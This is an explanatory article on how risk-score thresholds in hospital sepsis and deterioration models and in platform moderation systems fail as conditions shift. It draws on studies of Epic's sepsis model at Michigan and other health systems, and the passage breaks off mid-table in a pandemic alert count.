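# How changed conditions broke AI triage in hospitals and content moderation

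## How a score and a threshold decide which cases people see

Confidence-based triage divides work between software and people. A model gives every case a score, which determines whether software handles the case by itself, a person looks at it, or nobody does anything. Hospitals use this method to spot patients who are about to get worse, and online platforms use it to find posts that break their rules. Both have far more cases than their staff can examine.

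The number the system gives each case is a *risk score*, and the *threshold* is the score that triggers an alert, a referral, a removal or a human review. Whoever runs the system picks the threshold using old patient records or posts that reviewers have already labelled. The threshold then stays the same while patients, scanners, language and the supply of reviewers change. A threshold that suited last year's cases may give staff too many false alarms this year, or miss the cases it was meant to catch.

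### One threshold in a hospital

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a model from the health-records company Epic Systems. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked in four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the software turns 31 measurements from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100. It automatically alerts the patient's nurse and physician only when the score reaches 65. They then meet, run through a checklist of possible causes and consider what to do. Of 9,896 patients, 771 (7.8%) reached 65 at some point. This percentage is the *escalation rate*, the share of cases that cross the threshold and reach a person. Hospitals usually call it the alert rate.

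Stanford chose 65 as the alert threshold after testing the model on 6,232 of its own patients. In that test, about one in five alerts was followed by a deterioration, and the model alerted staff before about one in five of all deteriorations. A score of 65 does not mean a 65% chance of deterioration.

Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California, sends alerts about patients who may deteriorate to specially trained nurses working remotely, rather than directly to ward staff. These nurses read the patient's chart and then contact the rapid-response nurse on the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the model behind the alerts. It scores patients hourly and issues an alert when the risk of death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours reaches 8%. At that threshold,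 it catches 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Over three and a half years, 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays (8.0%) reached the threshold.

Whether a patient's score crosses the alert threshold probably does affect what happens to them. A Stanford patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. Gallo and colleagues used this as a natural experiment and estimated that, at the threshold, the alert lowered the share of patients who had a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to very large. They found no significant jump at 65 in data from a *silent run*, in which the software scores live patients but staff don't see the output. At Kaiser,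 Escobar and colleagues found that 30-day mortality after an alert was 16% lower in hospitals where the programme was running than in hospitals where it had not yet started.

A lower threshold would catch more cases, but people would have to answer more alerts. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which examined the early-warning score in a British hospital, lists competition for clinicians' attention among the consequences of a high alert rate.

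### Two thresholds on a platform

Unlike a hospital ward, a platform can let the software act alone. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, describes automated systems that check each item before it is posted. If they find no violation, the item goes up. If they find a possible violation, the item goes to human reviewers, unless the system has a "high degree of confidence", in which case it removes the item automatically. TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear-cut cases such as nudity.

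Software removes posts that score above an upper threshold, reviewers see those that score between it and a lower one, and the rest stay up. The gap between the thresholds determines the reviewers' workload, so staffing and thresholds are hard to separate. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on Facebook's simulator of review queues, notes that good use of human review capacity depends on the thresholds for every market and every queue. A post that crosses the lower threshold may still wait for review. Meta, which owns Facebook, orders its queue by how severe a post is and how fast it is spreading, as well as by how likely it is to break the rules.

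Meta also uses separate software for prediction and action. Its *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. Meta can therefore change a threshold without changing the model. It can also replace the model and keep the old threshold, which is riskier.

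Smaller sites buy their scores from commercial moderation services. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of these services, customers set their own threshold and use the scores in different ways. Some show the score to a moderator as guidance, some send a person only the posts that score near the threshold, and sites with little money may delete everything above it.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

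*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer.

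| Measure | Meaning | In the ovarian data |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are true cases | 434 of 894, 49% |
| Sensitivity | share of true cases that the model flags | 414 of 434, 95% |
| Specificity | share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged cases that are true cases | 414 of 578, 72% |
| Escalation rate | share of all cases that cross the threshold | 578 of 894, 65% |

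A 10% threshold should be judged by the harm that errors cause. Here a flag means more extensive surgery, so a surgeon who operates at 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that a patient needed. Van Calster and colleagues argue that medical judgements of this sort should set the threshold, and that it is a mistake to look for the cut-off that maximises some statistic.

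Terms differ between fields. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", and Meta's *Precision* uses the latter word for the share of content Meta acted on that broke the rules. In cancer screening, the *screening recall rate* is the share of screened people whom a clinic calls back for more tests, which is an escalation rate, not sensitivity. On platforms, "prevalence" means the share of *views* that fall on violating content, which Facebook (2019) estimates by labelling a sample of what people saw.

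Prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together fix the escalation rate:

escalation rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The part before the plus sign is the true cases that cross the threshold. The part after it is the false alarms. PPV is the true cases as a share of the whole:

PPV = prevalence × sensitivity ÷ escalation rate

For the ovarian data, the first formula gives 0.463 + 0.184 = 0.647, or 578 of the 894 women. The second gives 0.463 ÷ 0.647, or 72%.

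### Noisy and silent failures

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 have the illness the model is meant to detect. The model's sensitivity is 0.80, so it flags 40 of the 50 ill patients and misses 10. Its specificity is 0.90, so it also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients. Staff get 135 alerts, about 30% of which are correct.

Conditions then change while the threshold stays the same. Either healthy patients start to score higher, which lowers specificity to 0.80, or ill patients start to score lower, which lowers sensitivity to 0.50.

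| | Alerts | True alerts | False alarms | PPV | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 135 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| Healthy patients score higher | 230 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |
| Ill patients score lower | 120 | 25 | 95 | 21% | 25 |

When healthy patients score higher, nurses have 70% more alerts to answer and will complain within days. This *noisy failure* wastes time and teaches people to ignore the system, but everyone knows about it. A *silent failure* happens when ill patients score lower. Misses rise from 10 to 25, but alerts fall only from 135 to 120, which staff could mistake for a quiet week.

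In this hospital, each percentage point of lost specificity adds 9.5 alerts, and each point of lost sensitivity removes half an alert. The ratio is 19 to 1 because there are 19 healthy patients for every ill one, and it grows as the illness becomes rarer. The two changes can also cancel out in the alert count. If specificity fell to about 0.884 and sensitivity to 0.50, the count would be back at 135, with 25 ill patients missed.

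Following up the alerts helps only partly, because PPV falls in both of the bad rows. A drop in PPV is therefore a reason to investigate but not a diagnosis. To count misses directly, someone has to look at cases below the threshold. A hospital can often do this afterwards because a patient's deterioration is recorded, but a post that no one flagged leaves no such record. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before users reported it, up from 23.6%, but admitted that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If people switch to coded language that neither the classifier nor any user reports, the 97% figure doesn't change. For this reason, the company prefers to measure prevalence, which it estimates from content that people actually saw.

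When harmless posts start to score above the upper threshold, the software removes them automatically and they never enter the review queue. Even a large number of these false positives therefore adds no work for reviewers that day. The errors show up later, in users' appeals or in a sample check of what the software removed.

### A good ranking can sit on top of a bad threshold

The figure that developers most often quote for a model, *AUROC*, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, however high her risk.

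In that case, the problem would have been *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risk and how often the outcome happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease. Only a calibrated score is a probability. Moderation services often return scores from 0 to 1, which look like probabilities, but OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to that company's service, describes them only as the model's confidence.

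Calibration can worsen for years while AUROC stays steady. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, it overstated the risk by a factor of 2.7. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. A hospital that gave extra attention to everyone above a fixed predicted risk would very likely have flagged more and more patients as heart surgery got safer.

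### Where the changes come from

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Medical papers call this "dataset shift". *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, sorts the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. It cites the sepsis alerts that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020 as an extreme example, but many shifts are subtler.

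Technology includes the codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. In October 2015 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10). In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people and found that the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by 20% or more at the switch. Any model that used those codes was now receiving different inputs, even though people were no sicker or healthier than the month before. Platforms that use OpenAI's moderation scores face a similar problem. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, and warns customers that policies based on them may need recalibrating.

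Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* illustrates a change in population and setting with a model that predicts how patients with rheumatoid arthritis will fare. Its AUROC was 0.91 at the university hospital whose data trained it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. These results come from a test on old patient records, so they show that the model would have done badly at the second hospital, not that it failed while patients and staff were relying on it.

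Behaviour can change overnight when a celebrity's diagnosis makes the news and people with few or no symptoms come in for tests. The supplement's example is the "Angelina Jolie effect", in which more people referred themselves for genetic testing for breast cancer. The model and the disease stay the same, but prevalence falls among the people the model scores. In the invented hospital, a fall in prevalence from 5% to 2.5% would cut PPV from 30% to 17%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

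Finlayson and colleagues advise running a model silently before using it in a new clinical setting. This gives the local escalation rate within days. Sensitivity and PPV take longer to measure because they depend on which patients later fall ill.

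## Sepsis models moved from one hospital to another

Hospitals often skip the silent run that Finlayson and colleagues advise, and models that predict sepsis are the best-documented example. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software meant to give a few hours' warning. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly start using such software without testing it on their own patients.

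A model can do badly in a new hospital because the patients there are sicker, or because doctors order tests earlier or later than they did where the model was built. Showing that this has happened is hard because researchers disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

### What the Epic Sepsis Model calculates

Epic Systems, which also made the deterioration score used at Stanford, released its sepsis model in 2018. It had built the model on more than 400,000 patient visits or stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

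The first version is a penalised logistic regression. Each item it takes from a patient's record, such as a heart rate, a blood test or a drug order, has a fixed weight that is the same in every hospital. The software multiplies each item by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 100. "Penalised" means that training discourages large weights, so that quirks of the training data count for less.

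The software repeats this calculation every 15 minutes, and each hospital decides which score sets off an alert (MedCity News, 2021). Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8. A committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

The model's inputs include antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the software may then warn the doctor about a patient they are already treating. How often this happens depends on how promptly doctors in that hospital order the drugs, so the score reflects local habits as well as the patient's condition.

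### The 2021 test at Michigan

Michigan had a licence for the model. Epic told its customers that the model was highly accurate, but no independent researchers had checked. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee overseeing machine learning at the health system, and his colleagues did so in a 2021 study. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The patient developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%).

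The software calculated the scores during these stays, and the researchers later compared them with the outcomes. They excluded stays in which staff could have received an alert. The study therefore estimates how good the alerts would have been but does not measure how staff coped with them.

Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and PPV was 12%. The model would have set off an alert for 18% of the patients.

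These figures are consistent with one another. The exact prevalence was 6.6%, so the formula for the escalation rate gives:

0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17 = 0.022 + 0.159 = 0.181

PPV is then 0.022 ÷ 0.181, or 12%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. It missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis.

Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, so many of those misses would have done no harm. Most of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged also received timely antibiotics, so those alerts would have done little good. An alert might have helped the 183 who did not, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

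That assumes staff respond to only one alert per patient. If they had gone back to the patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis that would begin in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments for each case.

### How much of the gap was distribution shift?

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things, so moving the model to Michigan may not explain the whole fall from roughly 0.8 to 0.63.

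Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that a model built this way learns to predict the cases clinicians have recognised, at the time they recognise them. His team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the fall in AUROC to that removal. Singh said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and he did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

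Kamran and colleagues later tested how much the timing mattered. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They gave each stay the highest score the patient had reached, then varied the point at which they stopped counting scores while keeping the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis the same.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at 6 | PPV at 6 |
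|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the bottom row are for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The AUROC of 0.47 means that, before doctors acted, the model was no better than guessing at identifying which patients would develop sepsis.

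The 2021 result of 0.63 is very close to the 0.62 in the middle row. Kamran and colleagues also say the earlier study used scores from before sepsis began, a looser rule than the one in the university's account. Even the 0.63 probably includes some scores that rose because a doctor had already spotted the problem.

Some of the drop occurred because less data is available early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on file when the first telltale order came, against 79 when they met the criteria. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on doctors, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that excluded everything doctors ordered. It also got worse when they counted only the early scores, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

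So a stricter rule about timing can lower the AUROC by 0.25 in a single hospital, which is more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The definition of sepsis may matter too. In a validation that used diagnosis codes, Cull and colleagues (2023) found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range, although they studied different patients.

The 2021 comparison therefore cannot measure how moving the model affected its performance, nor does it show that the model worked well in new hospitals. Measuring the effect requires applying one definition and one timing rule in several hospitals. Wong and colleagues did this in 2026, when they tested Epic's second version in four health systems and ran the first version silently beside it. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a difference about as large as the gap that started the argument. Because the weights were the same everywhere,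 the difference must come from the patients, the care they received and how staff recorded it.

### Epic's reply about the threshold

Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before switching the model on. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic as saying that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and reports the company's view that doctors and nurses on the wards should have a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom the model might have caught in time.

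Epic was right that a hospital should set the alert threshold to suit the staff who respond. But 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and changing the threshold does not improve a model that ranks patients' risk poorly.

A rough calculation suggests that a higher threshold would have interrupted nurses far less but missed more cases of sepsis. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.63, then a specificity of 83% implies a sensitivity of 31%, close to the 33% that the researchers measured. Under the same assumption, if Michigan had raised the threshold until specificity reached 95%, the alert rate would have fallen from 18% to about 5%. Sensitivity would have fallen to about 12%, and PPV would have risen only to about 15%.

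A retrospective study of admissions to five other hospitals between June 2019 and December 2020 had similar results. At thresholds of 8 to 10, the model was more specific but missed a larger share of true cases, and its warnings came later than those of two older checklists for sepsis and organ failure, EHRIntelligence reported.

Epic also told reporters that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. Cull and colleagues' study offers some support. After a hospital introduced an alert based on the model, patients' odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower than before. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of no other study that suggests Epic's model benefits patients, and they doubt this one because it relied on billing codes. Staff who are looking for sepsis will diagnose more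 mild cases, so the death rate among diagnosed patients can fall even if the same number of people die.

### Sicker patients, and patients in a county emergency department

Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined why the first version did better in some hospitals than in others. They compared nine networked hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, when the pandemic was also pushing up alerts. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Someone on chemotherapy may have a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis.

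A hospital can't work out its own PPV by combining its sepsis rate with sensitivity and specificity measured elsewhere. The formula gives a higher PPV where sepsis is more common, but only the sepsis rate changes in that calculation. In practice, the things that make sepsis common also make it harder to recognise, so specificity falls and alerts can be less trustworthy than the formula suggests.

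Harris Health, a public health system in Houston, switched on the first version in December 2022, eighteen months after the Michigan results came out, and used a threshold of 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined all 145,885 adult encounters in Harris Health's two emergency departments during 2023. The model was in live use, and its alerts interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened a patient's chart.

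Staff saw alerts in 4.9% of encounters, while the same threshold would have flagged 18% of stays at Michigan. The populations differ, since an emergency department also treats minor injuries. But a hospital that had planned its staffing around Michigan's alert rate would have overestimated its own rate by a factor of nearly four.

Ostermayer and colleagues scored the alerts by whether sepsis followed within six hours, the window Epic recommends, and separately by whether the patient had sepsis at any time during the stay.

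| | Sepsis within six hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time in the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, sepsis | 550 | 2,253 |
| Alert, no sepsis | 6,633 | 4,930 |
| No alert, sepsis | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The difference comes entirely from 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but in the wrong order or too far apart. Under the six-hour rule, they count as false alarms. They are also left out of the total number of sepsis cases, which makes the result look better, because 550 is 14.7% of 3,730 cases but only 10% of all 5,433.

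The figure of 41.5% also makes the model look better than it was, because in half of the 2,253 cases the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Live use may also have improved the figures, because Ostermayer and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a blood culture, and an alert may prompt staff to order both.

The patients were 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, and they suspect that this mix differed from the one Epic built the model on and contributed to the poor results. That's a reasonable guess, but they don't report the model's accuracy for each group. In any case, the timing of the alerts looks much like what Kamran and colleagues found in Michigan.

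### A version that hospitals can train themselves

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaced the single set of weights with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct some of the errors left by earlier trees. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection.

For hospitals, the bigger change was local training. Epic fixes the model's design and the list of inputs. The health system matches those inputs to its own records and trains the model on its own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, used about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

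Wong and colleagues followed the second version through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting the day each one switched it on. All four had trained it locally. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each. The table below includes the share of encounters flagged, which is calculated from their other figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
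|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters flagged at that score | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The second version beat the first at every site and every threshold. It also depended less on what doctors had already ordered. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

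Even so, the hospitals differed after local training. Michigan had to flag nearly four times as large a share of its patients as MetroHealth to catch the same share of its sepsis cases. Michigan also had more than twice as much sepsis as MetroHealth and a lower PPV, as expected from Lyons and colleagues' results.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they catch on the ward. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with only 39% at Michigan. Michigan and Oregon are also large referral centres, where patients stay longer and have more complicated illnesses.

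The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour of a visit and had no blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because the second version cannot give a reliable score during that hour until the laboratory returns the count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If these patients count as misses, as they do from the patient's point of view, Michigan's threshold of 14 caught about 42% of its sepsis cases and Emory's threshold of 37 caught about 54%. A hospital could probably narrow the gap between these figures and 60% by drawing blood sooner, without changing the model.

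Staff also had to deal with more alerts than the PPVs in the table suggest, because those count each patient once, while the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Judging each prediction separately, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have had to answer or mute between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast at another hospital, where the AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

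These results come from live use, so alerts could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, which would make the model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates with those of earlier years and found no significant difference. They did not study whether fewer patients died.

By 2025 a better second version of Epic's sepsis model was available, but many customers had not switched to it. That May, Epic reported that 125 health care organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. By August, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The number of hospitals using the first version is uncertain because Epic's figures for it count organisations, which may each run one hospital or dozens.

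### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a company or regulator looked at the four scores that give 60% sensitivity (14, 29, 37 and 35) and told every hospital to use 25.

At Michigan, the threshold would rise from 14 to 25. Patients who score between 14 and 24 would no longer set off an alert, so sensitivity would drop below 60%. Each percentage point lost would mean about 13 more missed cases among the 1,345 that Michigan had in four months. There would also be fewer alerts, which nurses would probably welcome.

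At Emory, the threshold would fall from 37 to 25. The model would catch more than 60% of sepsis cases, and specificity would drop below 94%. Each percentage point of lost specificity would add about 525 false alarms over the two-month study, or nearly nine a day across Emory's six hospitals.

How much the number of alerts would change at each hospital depends on how many of its patients score in between, but the directions are certain. The same instruction would make Michigan miss sepsis cases without prompting complaints, while Emory would get too many alerts. If head office then looked only at the complaints, it would raise the threshold, and Michigan would miss even more cases.

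A more basic problem with a shared threshold is that local training gives Michigan and Emory two different models with the same name. Each model's scale comes from its own hospital's patients, so there is no reason to expect a score of 25 to mean the same thing at both. Local training makes the ranking better suited to each hospital, but each hospital then has to find its own threshold.

### A silent run at Mass General Brigham

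As Finlayson and colleagues recommend, Dutta and colleagues ran Mass General Brigham's locally trained model silently in nine hospitals between 17 March and 31 August 2024. The run covered 198,494 encounters, including emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home.

The researchers checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
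|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | the CDC's tracking of sepsis | 2.0% | 0.85 |

AUROC varied by 0.09 between sepsis definitions in the same patients, almost as much as the 0.10 it varied between Wong and colleagues' four health systems. A gap between a published AUROC and a local one may therefore come from different definitions, which is a reason to check them before attributing the gap to differences between patients. PPV varied even more, from 11.4% under Sepsis-3 to 6.8% under SEP-1 and 5.9% under the CDC's definition, at thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

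Under Sepsis-3, the best-balanced threshold for all encounters was 9, which caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of encounters. For patients who were later admitted from the emergency department, it was 18, which caught 69% of cases and flagged 36% of those patients. The threshold thus doubled even within one hospital group and one trained model. Using both would be awkward because staff do not know when a patient arrives whether that patient will be admitted. Both thresholds also come from the kind of statistical rule that Van Calster and colleagues warn against, so a hospital would still have to consider how many alerts its nurses can answer.

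Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in the model's weekly performance. That's encouraging, but the run lasted under six months and missed most of the winter, when flu and other respiratory infections are most common. The two measures they tracked, AUROC and a related summary of PPV and sensitivity, would have stayed the same if every patient's score had risen by five points, even though far more patients would have crossed a threshold of 9.

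The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which is still much better than the first version's 0.47 at Michigan. However, PPV never rose above 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached.

### Duke's model in Ohio

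Sepsis Watch, by contrast, was moved between hospitals without retraining. Duke University trained it on October 2014 to December 2015 records from its own hospital in North Carolina, and has used it there since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's measurements as a sequence and so can respond to how they change over time.

In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. In Duke's tests it had been 0.88 on patients held back from training and 0.94 on patients from a later period, so there was no sign that performance had dropped.

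The model gives scores from 0 to 1. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows how it would have done at each site with different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.6 everywhere, the results were:

| Emergency department | Encounters with sepsis | Sensitivity | PPV | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 84% | 20% | 29 |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 82% | 19% | 12 |
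| Green | 1.0% | 91% | 13% | 3 |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 86% | 18% | 3 |

Here one threshold would have worked acceptably at all four sites. PPV was lowest at Green, where sepsis was rarest, as the formula predicts when sensitivity and specificity stay about the same across sites.

Valan and colleagues' study shows that a model can keep its ranking ability after a move of several hundred miles and a gap of about five years, but it is too limited to show that Duke has solved a problem that Epic could not. It tested the model only in emergency departments, where Dutta and colleagues' results suggest sepsis is easiest to predict. For sepsis within the next eight hours, Epic's second version had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Valan and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour. All four departments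 belong to one health system, and Duke staff helped test their own model.

Valan and colleagues compared alert thresholds using old records, without changing any live threshold at Summa. At Akron City, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 would have cut alerts from 29 to 14 a day and raised PPV from 20% to 26%, but lowered sensitivity from 84% to 55%. They advise hospitals to set the threshold only after a silent trial, in which front-line clinicians look at flagged patients and judge whether they were worth reviewing.

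## Sepsis alerts and other hospital predictions in the pandemic

A hospital's patients can also change after it starts using a model. In the spring of 2020, American hospitals cancelled planned operations, people put off appointments and tests, and Covid-19 patients arrived. The software kept scoring patients with the same weights and thresholds. At the University of Michigan, nurses got so many sepsis alerts that the hospital switched them off within a month. At the University of Pennsylvania, a model for cancer patients began to prompt doctors less often, which is much harder to notice than too many alerts.

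### The pause at Michigan

When the pandemic began, Michigan was using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which had weak accuracy, with a threshold of 6. Soon after the first Covid-19 admissions, nurses reported far more alerts than before. Singh, whose committee oversaw the model, recalls in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the volume "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient. It did so because of the nurses' complaints, before anyone had measured whether the alerts had become less accurate. The hospital also lost the alerts' benefits, which the 2021 test suggests were small.

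Michigan's shutdown of the model was temporary. Finlayson and colleagues, including Singh, wrote in July 2021 that the committee had decided to "decommission" it, but by that November Singh was speaking in the present tense of a threshold of 6 for Michigan's inpatients. Kamran and colleagues gave the same threshold in 2024, and according to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, the first version triggered live alerts there until the second replaced it in November 2024. None of these accounts says when the alerts came back or mentions any change made before they did. Since the threshold was 6 both before and after, Michigan seems to have waited for its patients to go back to normal rather than adjust anything.

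### Fewer patients, more alerts

Singh and researchers at three other health systems later checked whether the nurses' impression was right and whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used scores from hospitals in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri between November 2019 and April 2020. The researchers aligned the hospitals by the date of the first Covid-19 case and counted one alert per day for each patient whose score reached 6. Because they applied the same threshold to every hospital, the counts show how many alerts it would have produced, which may differ from what staff saw, since Michigan's alerts, for example, were off by the end of the period.

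| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
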